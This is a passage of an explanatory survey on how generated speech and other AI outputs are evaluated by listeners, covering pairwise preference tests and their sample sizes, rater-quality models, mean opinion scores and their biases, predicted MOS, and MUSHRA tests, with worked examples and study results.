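N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 systems form 3 pairs, 7 form 21 and 28 form 378. The Bradley–Terry model does not need votes on every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the systems. But ranking two closely matched systems still takes many votes.

To see how many, suppose the true preference lies a distance δ from an even split, so that δ is 0.05 for a 55–45 preference. With n votes, the standard error is about 1/(2√n). A test at the 5% level detects a difference if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true share has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. Solving for n gives

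n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²).

Halving the preference therefore quadruples the number of votes. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True preference | Decisive votes for 80% power | For 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 49 | 66 |
| 60–40 | 196 | 263 |
| 55–45 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52–48 | about 4,900 | about 6,600 |

Only votes that pick one of the two outputs count towards the required sample size. If a fifth of the raters choose "no preference", the experimenter needs about 980 votes in total to detect a 55–45 preference with 80% power.

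Lee applied this formula to existing collections of votes to find out how often preferences are this close. The largest collection came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. Among 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes each, the median preference was about 82–18, which 26 votes would detect with 90% power. But six pairs were closer than 60–40, and a typical pair in that group needed about 500 votes.

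The same difficulty appeared outside chat. In a collection of votes on generated images, 14% of comparisons were closer than 60–40. For generated code, where voters could run the programs before choosing, 41% of model pairs were that close. The typical close comparison in either collection needed more than a thousand votes. These percentages are rough because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes, which can easily make a result look closer or more lopsided than it is.

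Lee proved that when the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, an experimenter cannot save many votes by concentrating on the prompts that best separate the models. Replaying old votes supported the proof. The strategy brought no gain on Chatbot Arena, and on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, it raised average statistical power only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

Lee recommends a fixed set of prompts when the budget is small, because people's preferences vary less from prompt to prompt. For pairs of models tested on both Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, this variation was about 1.5 times as large on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench's fixed set. However, the median preference was slightly weaker on MT-Bench, at about 79–21, and the closest contests there needed even more votes. A hand-picked set can also miss what users ask for.

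Lee also advises running a pilot with 30 to 100 decisive votes and using its result in the formula. In his example, 56% of 50 pilot votes favor one model, which implies a full study of about 730 votes for 90% power. But the confidence interval around 28 wins out of 50 runs from 42% to 70%, so the true preference could be strong enough to detect with 66 votes, or there could be no preference at all. A pilot can show that people strongly prefer one model, but it is a poor guide to the size of a slight preference. It is safer to choose beforehand the smallest preference that would change the decision and use that in the formula. If the company would switch voices only for a 60–40 preference, it needs 263 votes regardless of the pilot result.

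### Raters who guess

All these calculations assume that raters pay attention. Suppose 80% of attentive listeners would prefer the new voice, but half of the votes come from people clicking at random. The expected win rate falls to 65%, and detecting the preference takes four times as many votes.

Aczel and colleagues built a version of Bradley–Terry, called BBQ, that estimates how far to trust each rater. It gives rater r a quality q between 0 and 1 and assumes that

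P(r prefers A to B) = q × a/(a + b) + (1 − q) × ½.

In other words, the rater judges properly with probability q and otherwise picks at random. The software alternates between estimating the probability that each vote was a real judgement and re-estimating the strengths and the raters' quality, with more weight on the votes more likely to be real. For example, if a rater has a quality of 0.5 and real judgements would favour A 80% of the time, a vote for A has a 62% chance of being a real judgement and a vote for B has a 29% chance.

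In a test of the method, 112 people compared images from 28 compression systems and chose the one closer to a reference image. Fifty had passed checks of their eyesight and screen, and the other 62 were unscreened. Aczel and colleagues then resampled the raters at random 10,000 times and counted how often each method ranked the official winner of a compression contest first.

| Raters | Bayesian Bradley–Terry without rater quality | Crowd-BT, an older method with rater quality | BBQ |
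|---|---|---|---|
| 50 screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 62 unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All 112 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Most of the improvement came from screening the raters. Without any weighting, the 50 screened people identified the winner more reliably than all 112 together. BBQ helped find the winner when careless raters were present, but all three methods recovered the full ranking about equally well. Part of BBQ's lead also depended on the settings. When the unweighted model started by assuming that the systems were nearly equal in strength, it found the winner 99.5% of the time with all the raters, though its full ranking became slightly less accurate. Two of the researchers worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of rater evaluation and paid for the user study.

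The larger risk is that the model measures a rater's reliability by their agreement with others. If 70% of listeners prefer the crisp voice, someone who consistently chooses the warm one will look like they are guessing, and the software will give their answers less weight. This approach is reasonable for image compression, where raters match a picture to an original, but for voices or music it can treat a minority taste as noise. Trials with a known answer, such as a clean clip against a badly distorted one, detect inattention without penalising taste.

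### Seven speech systems in ten Indian languages

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared seven text-to-speech systems on 5,357 sentences in ten Indian languages. Many of the sentences mixed in English words, as everyday Indian speech does, and others contained numerals or formulas. The 1,915 raters, all native speakers, made more than 120,000 comparisons. Before they started, they had to pass a test by picking a clean recording over a degraded one, and then practised explaining their choices.

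Each rater read the sentence, heard two anonymous clips in random order, and chose "Model A", "Model B", "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The software locked this answer before showing six more questions, about intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, background noise and "hallucinations", meaning skipped words or unintended sounds. If the six questions had come first, raters might have felt obliged to add up their answers instead of reporting which clip they liked.

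Anand and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used the bootstrap to measure its uncertainty. They drew a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with some votes appearing several times and others not at all, and fitted the model again. They did this 500 times and used the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the confidence interval.

| Rank | System | Score | Win rate | Languages |
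|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | 1,129 ± 3 | 70% | 10 |
| 2 | Eleven Labs v3 | 1,056 ± 2 | 57% | 9 |
| 2 | Sonic 3 | 1,051 ± 3 | 56% | 8 |
| 4 | Bulbul v3 Beta | 1,022 ± 3 | 52% | 9 |
| 5 | Speech 2.8 HD | 994 ± 6 | 47% | 2 |
| 6 | GPT-4o-mini TTS | 943 ± 4 | 40% | 5 |
| 7 | Indic F5 | 806 ± 3 | 19% | 10 |

Gemini leads Eleven Labs by 72 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 60%. It leads Indic F5, an open system, by 323 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 87%. Eleven Labs and Sonic share second place. The gap between them corresponds to a win rate of less than 51%, which would hardly matter to a buyer even if it were certain.

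The margins of error are probably a little too small, because each rater cast about 63 votes on average and a bootstrap that treats those votes as independent understates the uncertainty. Resampling raters instead of individual votes, as Aczel and colleagues did, avoids this. The overall ranking also hides differences between uses. Speech 2.8 HD's score comes from only two languages, and Bulbul rose from 1,013 points on sentences written entirely in words to 1,048 on sentences with numerals and symbols. The second figure is more relevant to a bank whose app reads out account balances.

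The six later questions gave some idea of what raters valued. Anand and colleagues used some of the languages to train a program to predict the overall choice from the six answers, and it was right 86% of the time in the others. Expressiveness and intelligibility contributed most to its predictions. Noise and hallucinations contributed least, probably because most of the systems rarely failed on them, though raters would still reject a voice that often skipped words.

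Locking the first answer prevents the six questions from changing it, but that answer can still influence how raters answer the six questions. A rater who has just chosen clip A may call it more expressive to be consistent. The 86% may therefore partly reflect raters justifying their first choice. Having a separate group answer only the six questions would show how much.

The study also tested how much data such a ranking needs. Smaller samples of 100 to 200 raters usually reproduced the full order of the systems almost exactly, as did about 1,000 sentences when 200 raters judged five or seven systems. The scores were much less certain at that size. With 200 raters and five systems, the intervals were about 17 points wide on average, so systems with similar scores could still swap ranks.

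### Acceptable, better for what reason, and better by how much

A preference vote cannot show whether the winner is good enough to use. StepFun's newer system won 82% of its comparisons with five commercial rivals on a question about sounding like a real person, but the test included no human recordings. The sentences came from real human speech, so recordings of people saying them would have been a natural addition. Without them, the result shows that the system sounded more human than its rivals, but not whether any of the six sounded human.

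The "both bad" button supplies part of the missing information, but raters' standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of chatbots that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Preferences between the chatbots were more stable, as the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

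Chen and colleagues found that the drift affected nearly all the chatbots alike, so they could estimate it from some pairs and subtract it from others. This cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. A company that tests its voices every year can make a similar correction by including a few old pairs of clips each time. If "both bad" votes rise on those pairs too, the listeners have changed. The old pairs make the years comparable, but they don't measure how many "both bad" votes customers will tolerate.

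A vote also doesn't show why someone preferred an output. Sun and colleagues let users of AI data-analysis tools tick reasons for their choices, and the most common was that the winning report was "more complete". Reports with more figures and tables, and those that took longer to produce, also won more often, even after the analysis controlled for which models had written them. But these reports may have won because they contained better analysis. Experimenters can test whether a property affects votes by changing only that property, for example by making one of two identical clips louder, but they can only do this for properties they have thought of.

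Preference tests don't measure how large the difference between two outputs is, as *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) notes. If the old voice has a faint hiss and the new one is otherwise identical, 95% of listeners may choose the new voice, which would put it more than 500 points ahead even if few of them minded the hiss. A large lead in points shows that people choose consistently, and a tiny but obvious flaw is enough to make them do so.

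CMOS helps a little, because it lets listeners call the hiss-free voice only "slightly better". Researchers can also collect absolute ratings for some of the outputs and tie the preference scale to them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* does this with paintings. Its software fits strengths to the experts' votes, with a penalty for strengths that differ from the ratings experts gave on a five-point scale. The votes determine the fine order. The overall level comes from the ratings, so it is unreliable if they are.

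## MOS: rating one output at a time

In absolute category rating (ACR), raters judge each clip by itself, and their ratings are averaged into a mean opinion score (MOS). This helps a company judge whether a voice is good enough to release, which it may not learn from knowing which of two voices its customers prefer.

### The telephone method

Absolute category rating (ACR) comes from telephone circuit testing. The ITU's 1993 standard P.80, which became P.800 in 1996, divided a listening test into source recordings, circuit conditions, experiment design and the listening session. Speech researchers have kept this outline but test speech generators instead of circuits.

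1. The experimenter chooses short sentences, generates each one with every system, and sets all the clips to the same loudness. Human recordings of the same sentences usually go in as one more "system", and listeners don't know they are there.
2. Software assigns the clips so that each listener hears every system but never hears the same sentence twice. With 11 systems, this takes 11 groups of listeners. The first group hears sentence 1 from system A and sentence 2 from system B, the second hears sentence 1 from B and sentence 2 from C, and so on until the groups have covered every combination.
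3. Listeners practise on a few clips that span the range of quality in the test.
4. After each clip, the listener chooses "excellent", "good", "fair", "poor" or "bad", which count as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.
5. The experimenter averages each system's ratings. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is their number. As with preference votes, the true margin is wider if a few listeners supplied most of the ratings.

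In a P.800 test, listeners may rate the quality of the speech, the effort needed to understand it, or its loudness, according to FORCE Technology. All three ratings run from 1 to 5, but a harsh, very clear voice could score well on effort and badly on quality. Some old reports are also easy to misread because they used a four-point scale. In 2009, ITU deleted the standard that described this scale, calling the scale obsolete.

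To prevent such confusion, ITU (2016) defined terms to show whether a MOS describes listening, talking or conversation, and whether it came from people or a computer model. A companion standard, also from ITU (2016), lists the minimum information to report with any MOS. Few papers on generated speech follow either standard.

### Pictures, video and other five-point ratings

The procedure hardly changes for video. Under P.910, viewers watch a clip of about ten seconds and choose from the same five labels. BT.500, the television standard, also has these labels, plus a separate scale for visible damage, from "imperceptible" to "very annoying".

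P.910 also describes a variant that corrects for how much viewers like a clip's subject. Viewers also rate the unprocessed original, which is not labeled, and the analyst subtracts its score from the processed clip's score and adds 5. If viewers give a football clip 4.2 in the original and 3.7 after compression, the corrected score is 4.5. A text-to-video generator has no original to subtract, so a low score may partly reflect what the prompt asked for.

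The same clip can also score half a point higher in one laboratory than in another, according to Fora Soft, a video software company.

Researchers use the same five-point format for generated images, music and chatbot answers, often with a separate question for each quality. Most of the experiments on what affects these ratings used speech. The factors they identified, such as the choice of labels and the other items in the test, are present in any medium, though the effects may differ in size.

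### One mean, two sets of ratings

Suppose 100 listeners each rate one clip of the company's old voice and one of its new voice.

| Rating | Old voice | New voice |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent (5) | 5 | 45 |
| Good (4) | 55 | 20 |
| Fair (3) | 35 | 5 |
| Poor (2) | 5 | 10 |
| Bad (1) | 0 | 20 |
| **MOS** | **3.6** | **3.6** |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Nearly all listeners find the old voice acceptable, but almost none find it excellent. Nearly half find the new voice excellent, and 30% find it poor or bad. A company that reads out safety announcements should keep the old voice, while a games studio that can discard bad clips before release might prefer the new one.

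The new voice may have low ratings because it reads most sentences very well but garbles the rest, or because it has an accent that some listeners love and others can't stand. Grouping the ratings by sentence shows which is happening. If the voice garbles some sentences, those few will have very low averages, whereas if listeners disagree about the accent, every sentence will have both 5s and 1s.

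Ratings in real MOS tests can split between the extremes. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) compared 187 systems from more than a decade of research in one MOS test. One of them, ESPnet-Merlin, received almost as many 1s as 5s. Across all systems, inter-rater agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Whether the labels are numbers

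The two voices tie at 3.6 only because each label is worth one point more than the label below it. If "excellent" were worth 6, the new voice would lead 4.05 to 3.65. If "bad" were worth 0, the old voice would lead 3.6 to 3.4. The listeners' answers don't show which spacing is right, and psychologists have found that people don't perceive the labels as evenly spaced. The spacing may also vary between languages.

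Cooper and colleagues recommend rank-based tests, which avoid the problem. They name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits paired ratings, and the Mann–Whitney U test, which suits separate groups. The Mann–Whitney test in effect compares every rating of one voice with every rating of the other and counts how often each voice is rated higher. In the example, the new voice is rated higher in 51% of these comparisons and lower in about a third. The test therefore favours the new voice (p ≈ 0.03), although the means are identical.

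Others treat the ratings as ordinary numbers. In *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) give the paired t-test as an example of how researchers compare two systems' scores, and they use Tukey's test themselves. Both tests compare averages. They concede that the assumptions of Tukey's test may not strictly hold.

There are also good arguments for averaging ratings and comparing the averages with a t-test. Single ratings are coarse, but the average of several hundred closely follows a bell curve, so a t-test rarely produces more false positives than it should. Averages also show the size of a difference in points, which a ranking does not. And because a MOS is itself an average, a researcher who reports one and then insists on a rank test has already assumed that the steps between ratings are equal.

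The two kinds of test usually agree, because most pairs of systems have similarly shaped rating distributions, with one shifted higher. They conflict when the shapes differ, as they do here. Neither test is wrong, because the t-test compares average scores while the rank test compares how often each voice is rated higher. A table of how many listeners chose each label lets readers see the conflict. Another option is ordinal regression, which estimates the spacing of the labels from the data, but it is rare in papers on generated speech.

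### How the other systems change the score

A system's MOS depends on the other systems in the test, partly because listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear (range-equalising bias). Suppose a system's underlying quality is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the systems in the test range from 10 to 90, a listener who stretches the five-point scale over that range will give it a 4. If they range from 60 to 90, the same listener will give it about 2.3.

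In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured the effect by repeatedly halving the set of 187 systems, each time keeping those with the higher original scores, until 11 were left. Five of the 11 were human recordings. Four new groups of listeners, 200 people in all, each rated one of the smaller sets. The number of clips per system doubled each time the number of systems halved, so everyone heard roughly as many clips as before.

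| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 (of 55 pairs) | Rank correlation of the top 11 with the original test | Largest fall in MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| 93 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and differences that the original test's wider range of quality had compressed became visible. The order of the systems also changed, so most of their original ranking had been noise. The two pairs that had differed significantly in the original test kept their order.

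Besides the number of systems, the listeners and the number of ratings per system changed. Native speakers of Japanese rated the original set, and native speakers of English rated the new ones. Among the new tests, the number of ratings per system tripled, which makes differences easier to detect. The two tests with 384 ratings per system found the same number of significant differences, so some of the rise from 11 to 25 may come from more data. The change of listeners might explain the rise from 2 to 11, but more data cannot, because the 93-system test had fewer ratings per system than the original.

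The last two tests are the most comparable, since both had English-speaking listeners and 384 ratings per system. The voice whose score fell furthest, an entry from 2011, scored 4.12 in the original test, about 3.2 among 23 systems and about 2.8 among 11. Removing 12 weaker systems thus lowered its score by a further 0.4 points. Chance would shift a score based on 384 ratings by only about a tenth of a point.

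Listeners only partly stretched their ratings to fill the scale. Those who heard only the best systems still chose high ratings more often than low ones, so they kept some idea of how speech should sound. Ratings also fell less for the best systems than for the worst, and a professional audiobook reader's recordings gained 0.15 points in one of the new tests.

Adding strong systems to a test can make differences between older ones harder to detect. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) revisited the 2013 edition of the Blizzard Challenge, an annual text-to-speech contest. It retested the best example of each older technology alongside four modern voices. The older voices scored a point lower than they had in 2013. Their order stayed the same, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

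The same three researchers published four more experiments in 2024. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from the research centre where two of them worked, reports that the presence of both better and worse systems changed a system's MOS. The researchers concluded that MOS behaves as a relative score and advised using more robust methods such as MUSHRA until something better exists.

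The bias may have distorted the record of progress in the field. Cooper and Yamagishi collected published scores for Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system from Google:

| Year of publication | MOS reported for Tacotron 2 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.53 |
| 2020 | 4.20 |
| 2022 | 3.01 |

Cooper and Yamagishi stress that these figures are not comparable. The tests used different listeners, sentences and rating-scale steps, and the versions of Tacotron 2 differed in their training data and other components. But range-equalising bias would produce a steady fall in scores if researchers kept testing the system alongside better and better ones.

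The bias also makes it easy for developers to inflate their own scores, deliberately or not. A new voice tested beside three outdated ones will score higher than the same voice tested beside the current leaders. Cooper and Yamagishi advise leaving out weak systems when the aim is to separate several good ones, although whichever good system comes last will then get a low score.

### The question, the sentences and the speaker

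Two MOS tests can also differ in what listeners believe they are rating. Cooper and colleagues note that papers often report "naturalness" when the question to listeners used a different word. Cooper and Yamagishi told their listeners that every voice was computer-generated and asked about its "overall quality", although some of the clips were human recordings. Their labels ran from "very good" to "very bad" instead of "excellent" to "bad". "Very good" and "excellent" both count as 5, but a listener might call a voice "very good" and hesitate to call it "excellent".

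Some tests also allow half points, which turns five options into nine. A listener who can't decide between "good" and "excellent" can then choose 4.5, so the average may change even if listeners' opinions don't.

Even real human speech gets different ratings depending on the text, the speaker and the recording quality. In Cooper and Yamagishi's 2021 test, human recordings of news sentences averaged 4.36, while recordings of sentences from books averaged 4.09. An actor's expressive line can sound odd without the rest of the story. Listeners also preferred professional speakers to amateurs, and they rated one speaker's recordings from the 2009 Blizzard Challenge above the same person's recordings from 2008, which were of poorer technical quality.

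If a company builds its new voice from a professional actor's recordings and its old voice from an amateur's, the difference in ratings may reflect the speakers more than the software. Poorly prepared human recordings can also make synthetic speech seem more natural than a person's. King suspects that when this happens, the researchers have usually cut the recordings clumsily out of longer passages, so the intonation no longer fits the isolated sentence.

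A score such as "MOS 4.3" is close to meaningless without details of the test. Cooper and colleagues ask authors to report the number of listeners, clips per system and ratings per clip, the exact question, the range and steps of the scale, and the statistical test.

### How many listeners

Many published scores come from very few listeners. In *Are we using enough listeners?* (2015), Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter counted the listeners in speech papers at Interspeech 2014, a leading conference. Of the 22 studies with MOS tests, 13 had 20 listeners or fewer, and eight of those had ten or fewer.

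To find out how many listeners are enough, Wester and colleagues used ratings from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, which compared 11 systems including human speech. For each group size, they drew 1,000 smaller groups of listeners at random, counted the significant differences between systems in each group's ratings, and compared the group's ranking with the one from all 194 listeners. Thirty paid listeners in soundproof booths, each rating most systems five times, reproduced the full ranking almost exactly, with a correlation above 0.98.

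The results also depended on the type of listener. Online volunteers found the fewest differences, perhaps because they used poor loudspeakers. Speech experts found many, but their ranking of the voices by similarity to the target speaker agreed least with the overall ranking, so they may have firm opinions that the public doesn't share.

Wester and colleagues recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 ratings for each MOS, and considerably more for tests on crowdsourcing sites. They also recommend using a wide range of sentences, because scores differed substantially between groups of listeners who heard different sentences.

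These minimums suit comparisons of systems that differ greatly in quality. With 150 independent ratings per system and a standard deviation of 1, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.3 points. Detecting a gap of 0.1 takes nearly 1,600 ratings per system. Fewer ratings are needed if the same listeners rate the same sentences from each system, but a test with 150 ratings per system will still miss many of the differences between today's best voices.

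### Scores from a computer

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so many papers now report a MOS predicted by a program. Researchers train the program on clips and ratings from old listening tests, then use it to score new clips. Cooper and colleagues point out that this score isn't anyone's opinion and want authors to call it "predicted MOS".

A program that predicts human ratings can rank systems much as people do and still misjudge many pairs of them. Kusunoki and colleagues tested six such programs on speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings. For each pair of enhancement systems, they checked whether the program agreed with human ratings about which was better, or that the two were within 0.125 points of each other. In a set of 23 systems, the best program agreed on only 76.8% of comparisons, although its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.94 with the human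 ranking.

Agreement was lower on a second set, ranging from 9.4% to 65.7%. These percentages are rough because that set had only five systems, which make ten pairs. UTMOS, a popular program trained mainly on text-to-speech, had the lowest agreement there but reached 72.8% on the larger set.

Further training on human ratings of the same speakers and systems raised one program's agreement on the small set from 49.4% to 98.8%. When the speakers and systems were new to the program, as they would be for a developer with a new system, agreement was only 44.2%. Predicted scores can help discard obviously bad versions during development, but they can't show which of two good systems people would rate higher.

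### Whether to keep using MOS

Leading speech researchers now openly criticize MOS. In their 2025 guidelines for reviewers, Cooper and colleagues write that the basic naturalness test has become saturated, meaning good systems all score near the top. Like King, they reject comparisons of MOS values from different tests, so a developer claiming an improvement over a rival system has to include that system in the same test. They advise reviewers not to mark a paper down merely for lacking a MOS test, and to name the systems to include if they ask for one.

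In *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (2025), Bailly, André and colleagues cite the latest Blizzard Challenge, where listeners who rated isolated sentences on a single scale could not tell the best synthetic speech from human recordings. Closer comparisons of the same sentences still exposed weaknesses. The 22 researchers offer no universal replacement for single-scale ratings and argue that the choice of test should depend on how the speech will be used. For example, an audiobook voice has to pronounce a name the same way for hours, and a rating of one sentence can't show whether it does.

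King wrote in 2025 that the MOS paradigm is "no longer fit for purpose", and he kept that verdict when he made minor edits to his survey in November 2026. He has led the Blizzard Challenge since 2007 and acknowledges that the contest made MOS the standard. He objects that the other systems in a test influence the scores and that listeners hear clips without context. He adds that an average doesn't show why one system beat another, since a mispronounced word and a buzzing sound both lower the score.

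These verdicts are not fully independent, because King, Cooper, Yamagishi and Le Maguer are all among the 22 authors with Bailly and ran most of the experiments described above. But their results agree across different sets of systems, and several of these researchers are criticising a method they used for years.

MOS still has practical advantages. Cooper and Yamagishi's test included 187 systems, which form 17,391 pairs. That is too many to compare one by one, but 304 listeners could each rate one clip from every system. A Bradley–Terry model doesn't need votes on every pair, which reduces this advantage, but each vote still requires two clips. Repeating a large MOS test also tends to produce a similar ranking, even when the scores shift.

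MOS needs no reference either, so it works for a newly generated song or picture. It also gives at least a rough idea of absolute quality, which a preference test does not. A company testing a new voice can make the score easier to interpret by including human recordings and its current voice in every test for comparison.

King would rather researchers used several methods, but if they want a single replacement for MOS, he recommends MUSHRA. No listener could handle a MUSHRA screen with 187 sliders, though. With that many systems, a MOS test can narrow them to the few that deserve a closer comparison.

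## MUSHRA: rating several outputs against a reference

ITU recommends at most 12 clips in each MUSHRA trial, including the hidden reference and two anchors, which leaves room for at most nine systems. The method was designed for codecs whose flaws everyone could hear, such as those for early internet radio, and most of its rules suit that purpose. Speech researchers now use it to evaluate generators, where several of those rules cause problems.

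### One trial, step by step

Suppose the company wants to compare its old voice, its new voice and two rivals.

1. Each listener trains before the test. Training is compulsory and covers the full range of quality as well as the software. Listeners may point out flaws to one another, but they may not discuss how they would score them.
2. The screen shows a button marked "reference", which plays the human recording, and seven buttons that don't reveal what they play. Four play the systems, one plays a hidden copy of the recording, and two play the anchors, which lack the sound above 3.5 kHz or 7 kHz. Clips last about ten seconds, because listeners tend to judge longer ones by how they begin and end.
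3. The listener plays the clips in any order, as often as they like, and can jump from one to another at any moment.
4. Each clip has a slider from 0 to 100, divided into five equal bands from "bad" to "excellent". Only the slider for the clip now playing should move, because some listeners otherwise score the wrong clip.
5. When the scores look right, the listener submits them and goes on to the next sentence. For four systems, ITU suggests about six test items.

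The analyst then excludes as unreliable anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items, which means at least four items in a test of 20. The same limit applies to listeners who score the 7 kHz anchor above 90. But if more than a quarter of the listeners score the anchor that high on one item, the cause is probably the item, since removing high frequencies hardly changes a sound that has few of them.

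The ITU recommends experienced listeners, who notice small differences and give similar scores when they hear the same clip again. It considers 20 such listeners often enough if the test is tightly controlled.

### Why small differences show up

According to the ITU, MUSHRA listeners tend to estimate quality roughly first, then put the clips in order, then set exact scores. They order the clips by comparing them directly, so a slight difference between two voices can show up in the scores even when both are far from the reference.

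Having each listener rate both voices on one screen also reduces the number of scores needed, because the listener's strictness and the sentence's difficulty cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose each voice's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the two scores a listener gives on one screen have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of the difference is then 20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 12.6 points. Detecting a true lead of five points with 80% power takes about 50 pairs of scores. With separate groups of listeners, it would take about 250 scores for each voice.

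A typical MOS test loses much of this advantage because each listener hears a given sentence from only one system. A MUSHRA analysis can also lose it if the analyst uses a statistical test for separate groups instead of a paired one.

Because listeners compare clips directly, a clip's score also depends on the other clips on the screen. Range-equalising bias therefore affects MUSHRA too. The reference and anchors limit this bias by giving every listener the same examples of good and bad sound.

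### Flaws that are barely audible

For flaws so small that listeners may not notice them, the ITU recommends BS.1116 instead. The listener compares the open reference with two clips, a hidden copy of the reference and the processed version, and has to identify and grade the processed one. If a listener keeps marking down the hidden copy, the experimenter knows that the listener can't hear the flaw.

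MUSHRA listeners hear the flaws easily but have to decide how bad each one is, for instance whether a muffled clip is worse than a warbling one. BS.1116 is poor at separating low-quality systems, partly because its listeners never compare two systems directly.

The ITU says MUSHRA scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80. If most are above 80, the results may be invalid because the listeners were inexperienced, the material was too easy, or the method was wrong for the systems. By that standard, MUSHRA is a doubtful choice for the best speech generators. BS.1116 is no better for them, because any audible difference from the recording counts as a flaw.

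### Where generated speech doesn't fit

MUSHRA has a similar problem because its standard question covers "any and all detected differences between the reference and the object". A listener who follows it strictly would mark down a reading of "I like apples" that differs from the reference only in which word it stresses.

Different readings also make the hidden reference easy to find. Codec versions of one recording share its timing, so a listener can switch between them mid-word and hear only the distortion the codec added. Generated clips differ from the recording in pace and melody, so only the hidden copy matches the open reference exactly. A listener who has been told that one clip should be rated 100 can find it without judging quality.

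The standard anchors don't have the flaws of generated speech, and replacing them is hard. The ITU wants the two anchors to score 20 to 30 points apart, and each to be degraded by about the same amount on every item. Speech researchers haven't agreed on how to make anchors that meet these requirements.

The exclusion rule assumes that the reference is the best clip. If a synthetic voice reads some sentences better than the human speaker did, an attentive listener may give the human recording 80 on those sentences. If this happens often enough, the analyst will discard that listener's scores and keep those of listeners who always rate the human recording highest.

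### Hindi, Tamil and English voices

*Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these problems matter. In the study, 492 native speakers of Hindi or Tamil each rated five versions of 100 sentences, for a total of 246,000 ratings. The five versions were a human recording, an anchor, and the output of three text-to-speech systems (FastSpeech2, VITS and StyleTTS2). Of the listeners, 213 took the standard test and the rest took modified versions.

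As a check, 15 other listeners per language compared each system with the human recording on the CMOS scale, without knowing which clip was which. The researchers later ran a smaller English study, with 30 listeners for MUSHRA and 15 for CMOS. A positive CMOS in the table means listeners preferred the system to the human recording.

| Clip | Hindi MUSHRA | Hindi CMOS | Tamil MUSHRA | Tamil CMOS | English MUSHRA | English CMOS |
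|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 84.2 | – | 85.2 | – | 82.6 | – |
| StyleTTS2 | 66.7 | -0.11 | 71.4 | +0.24 | 73.3 | +0.21 |
| VITS | 67.7 | -0.10 | 65.7 | -0.57 | 72.8 | +0.02 |
| FastSpeech2 | 64.2 | -0.66 | 65.0 | -0.60 | 56.9 | -0.78 |
| Anchor | 70.8 | – | 20.1 | – | 41.9 | – |

In English, StyleTTS2 scored nine points below the human recording under MUSHRA, but in direct comparisons listeners preferred StyleTTS2 44% of the time and the human 39%, and called the rest equal. The mismatch was larger in Tamil, where StyleTTS2 won 54% of comparisons but scored 14 points lower under MUSHRA.

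Such a conflict doesn't by itself show which test is wrong. If listeners in a MUSHRA test were rating how faithfully each clip copied the recording, they could rightly rate the recording highest. But these listeners had to rate naturalness and overall quality, so a clip should not have lost points merely for differing from the recording.

Varadhan and colleagues blame reference-matching bias. In a survey of 89 participants after the test, 55% said they preferred one of two clips because it was closer to the reference. The survey listed that reason as an answer option, which probably raised the figure. Only 42% said the reference recordings were excellent on average.

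As the researchers tightened the exclusion rule by raising the minimum score that a listener had to give the hidden reference, the average for the human recording rose and the systems' averages fell. The order of the systems stayed the same. The choice of cutoff might not matter to a developer who wants only a ranking, but it changes the measured distance to human speech.

### The anchor that beat every synthesiser

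The Hindi anchor was the human recording without its high frequencies. It scored 70.8, three points above the best synthetic voice, so it could not mark the lower part of the scale.

Varadhan and colleagues attribute this result to reference-matching too, because the anchor keeps the intonation of the recording. However, the anchor also scored higher than all three systems when a separate group of listeners had no labelled reference to match. A simpler explanation is that Hindi listeners found slightly degraded human speech more natural than clean synthetic speech.

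For Tamil, the researchers built an anchor from StyleTTS2's output. They flattened the pitch, slowed the speech, added mispronunciations, and skipped and repeated words in a fifth of the clips. The anchor scored 20.1, which is low, as intended. The systems being tested still scored well below the human recording. The researchers concluded that a bad anchor has little effect on the other scores and that testers could save money by leaving anchors out.

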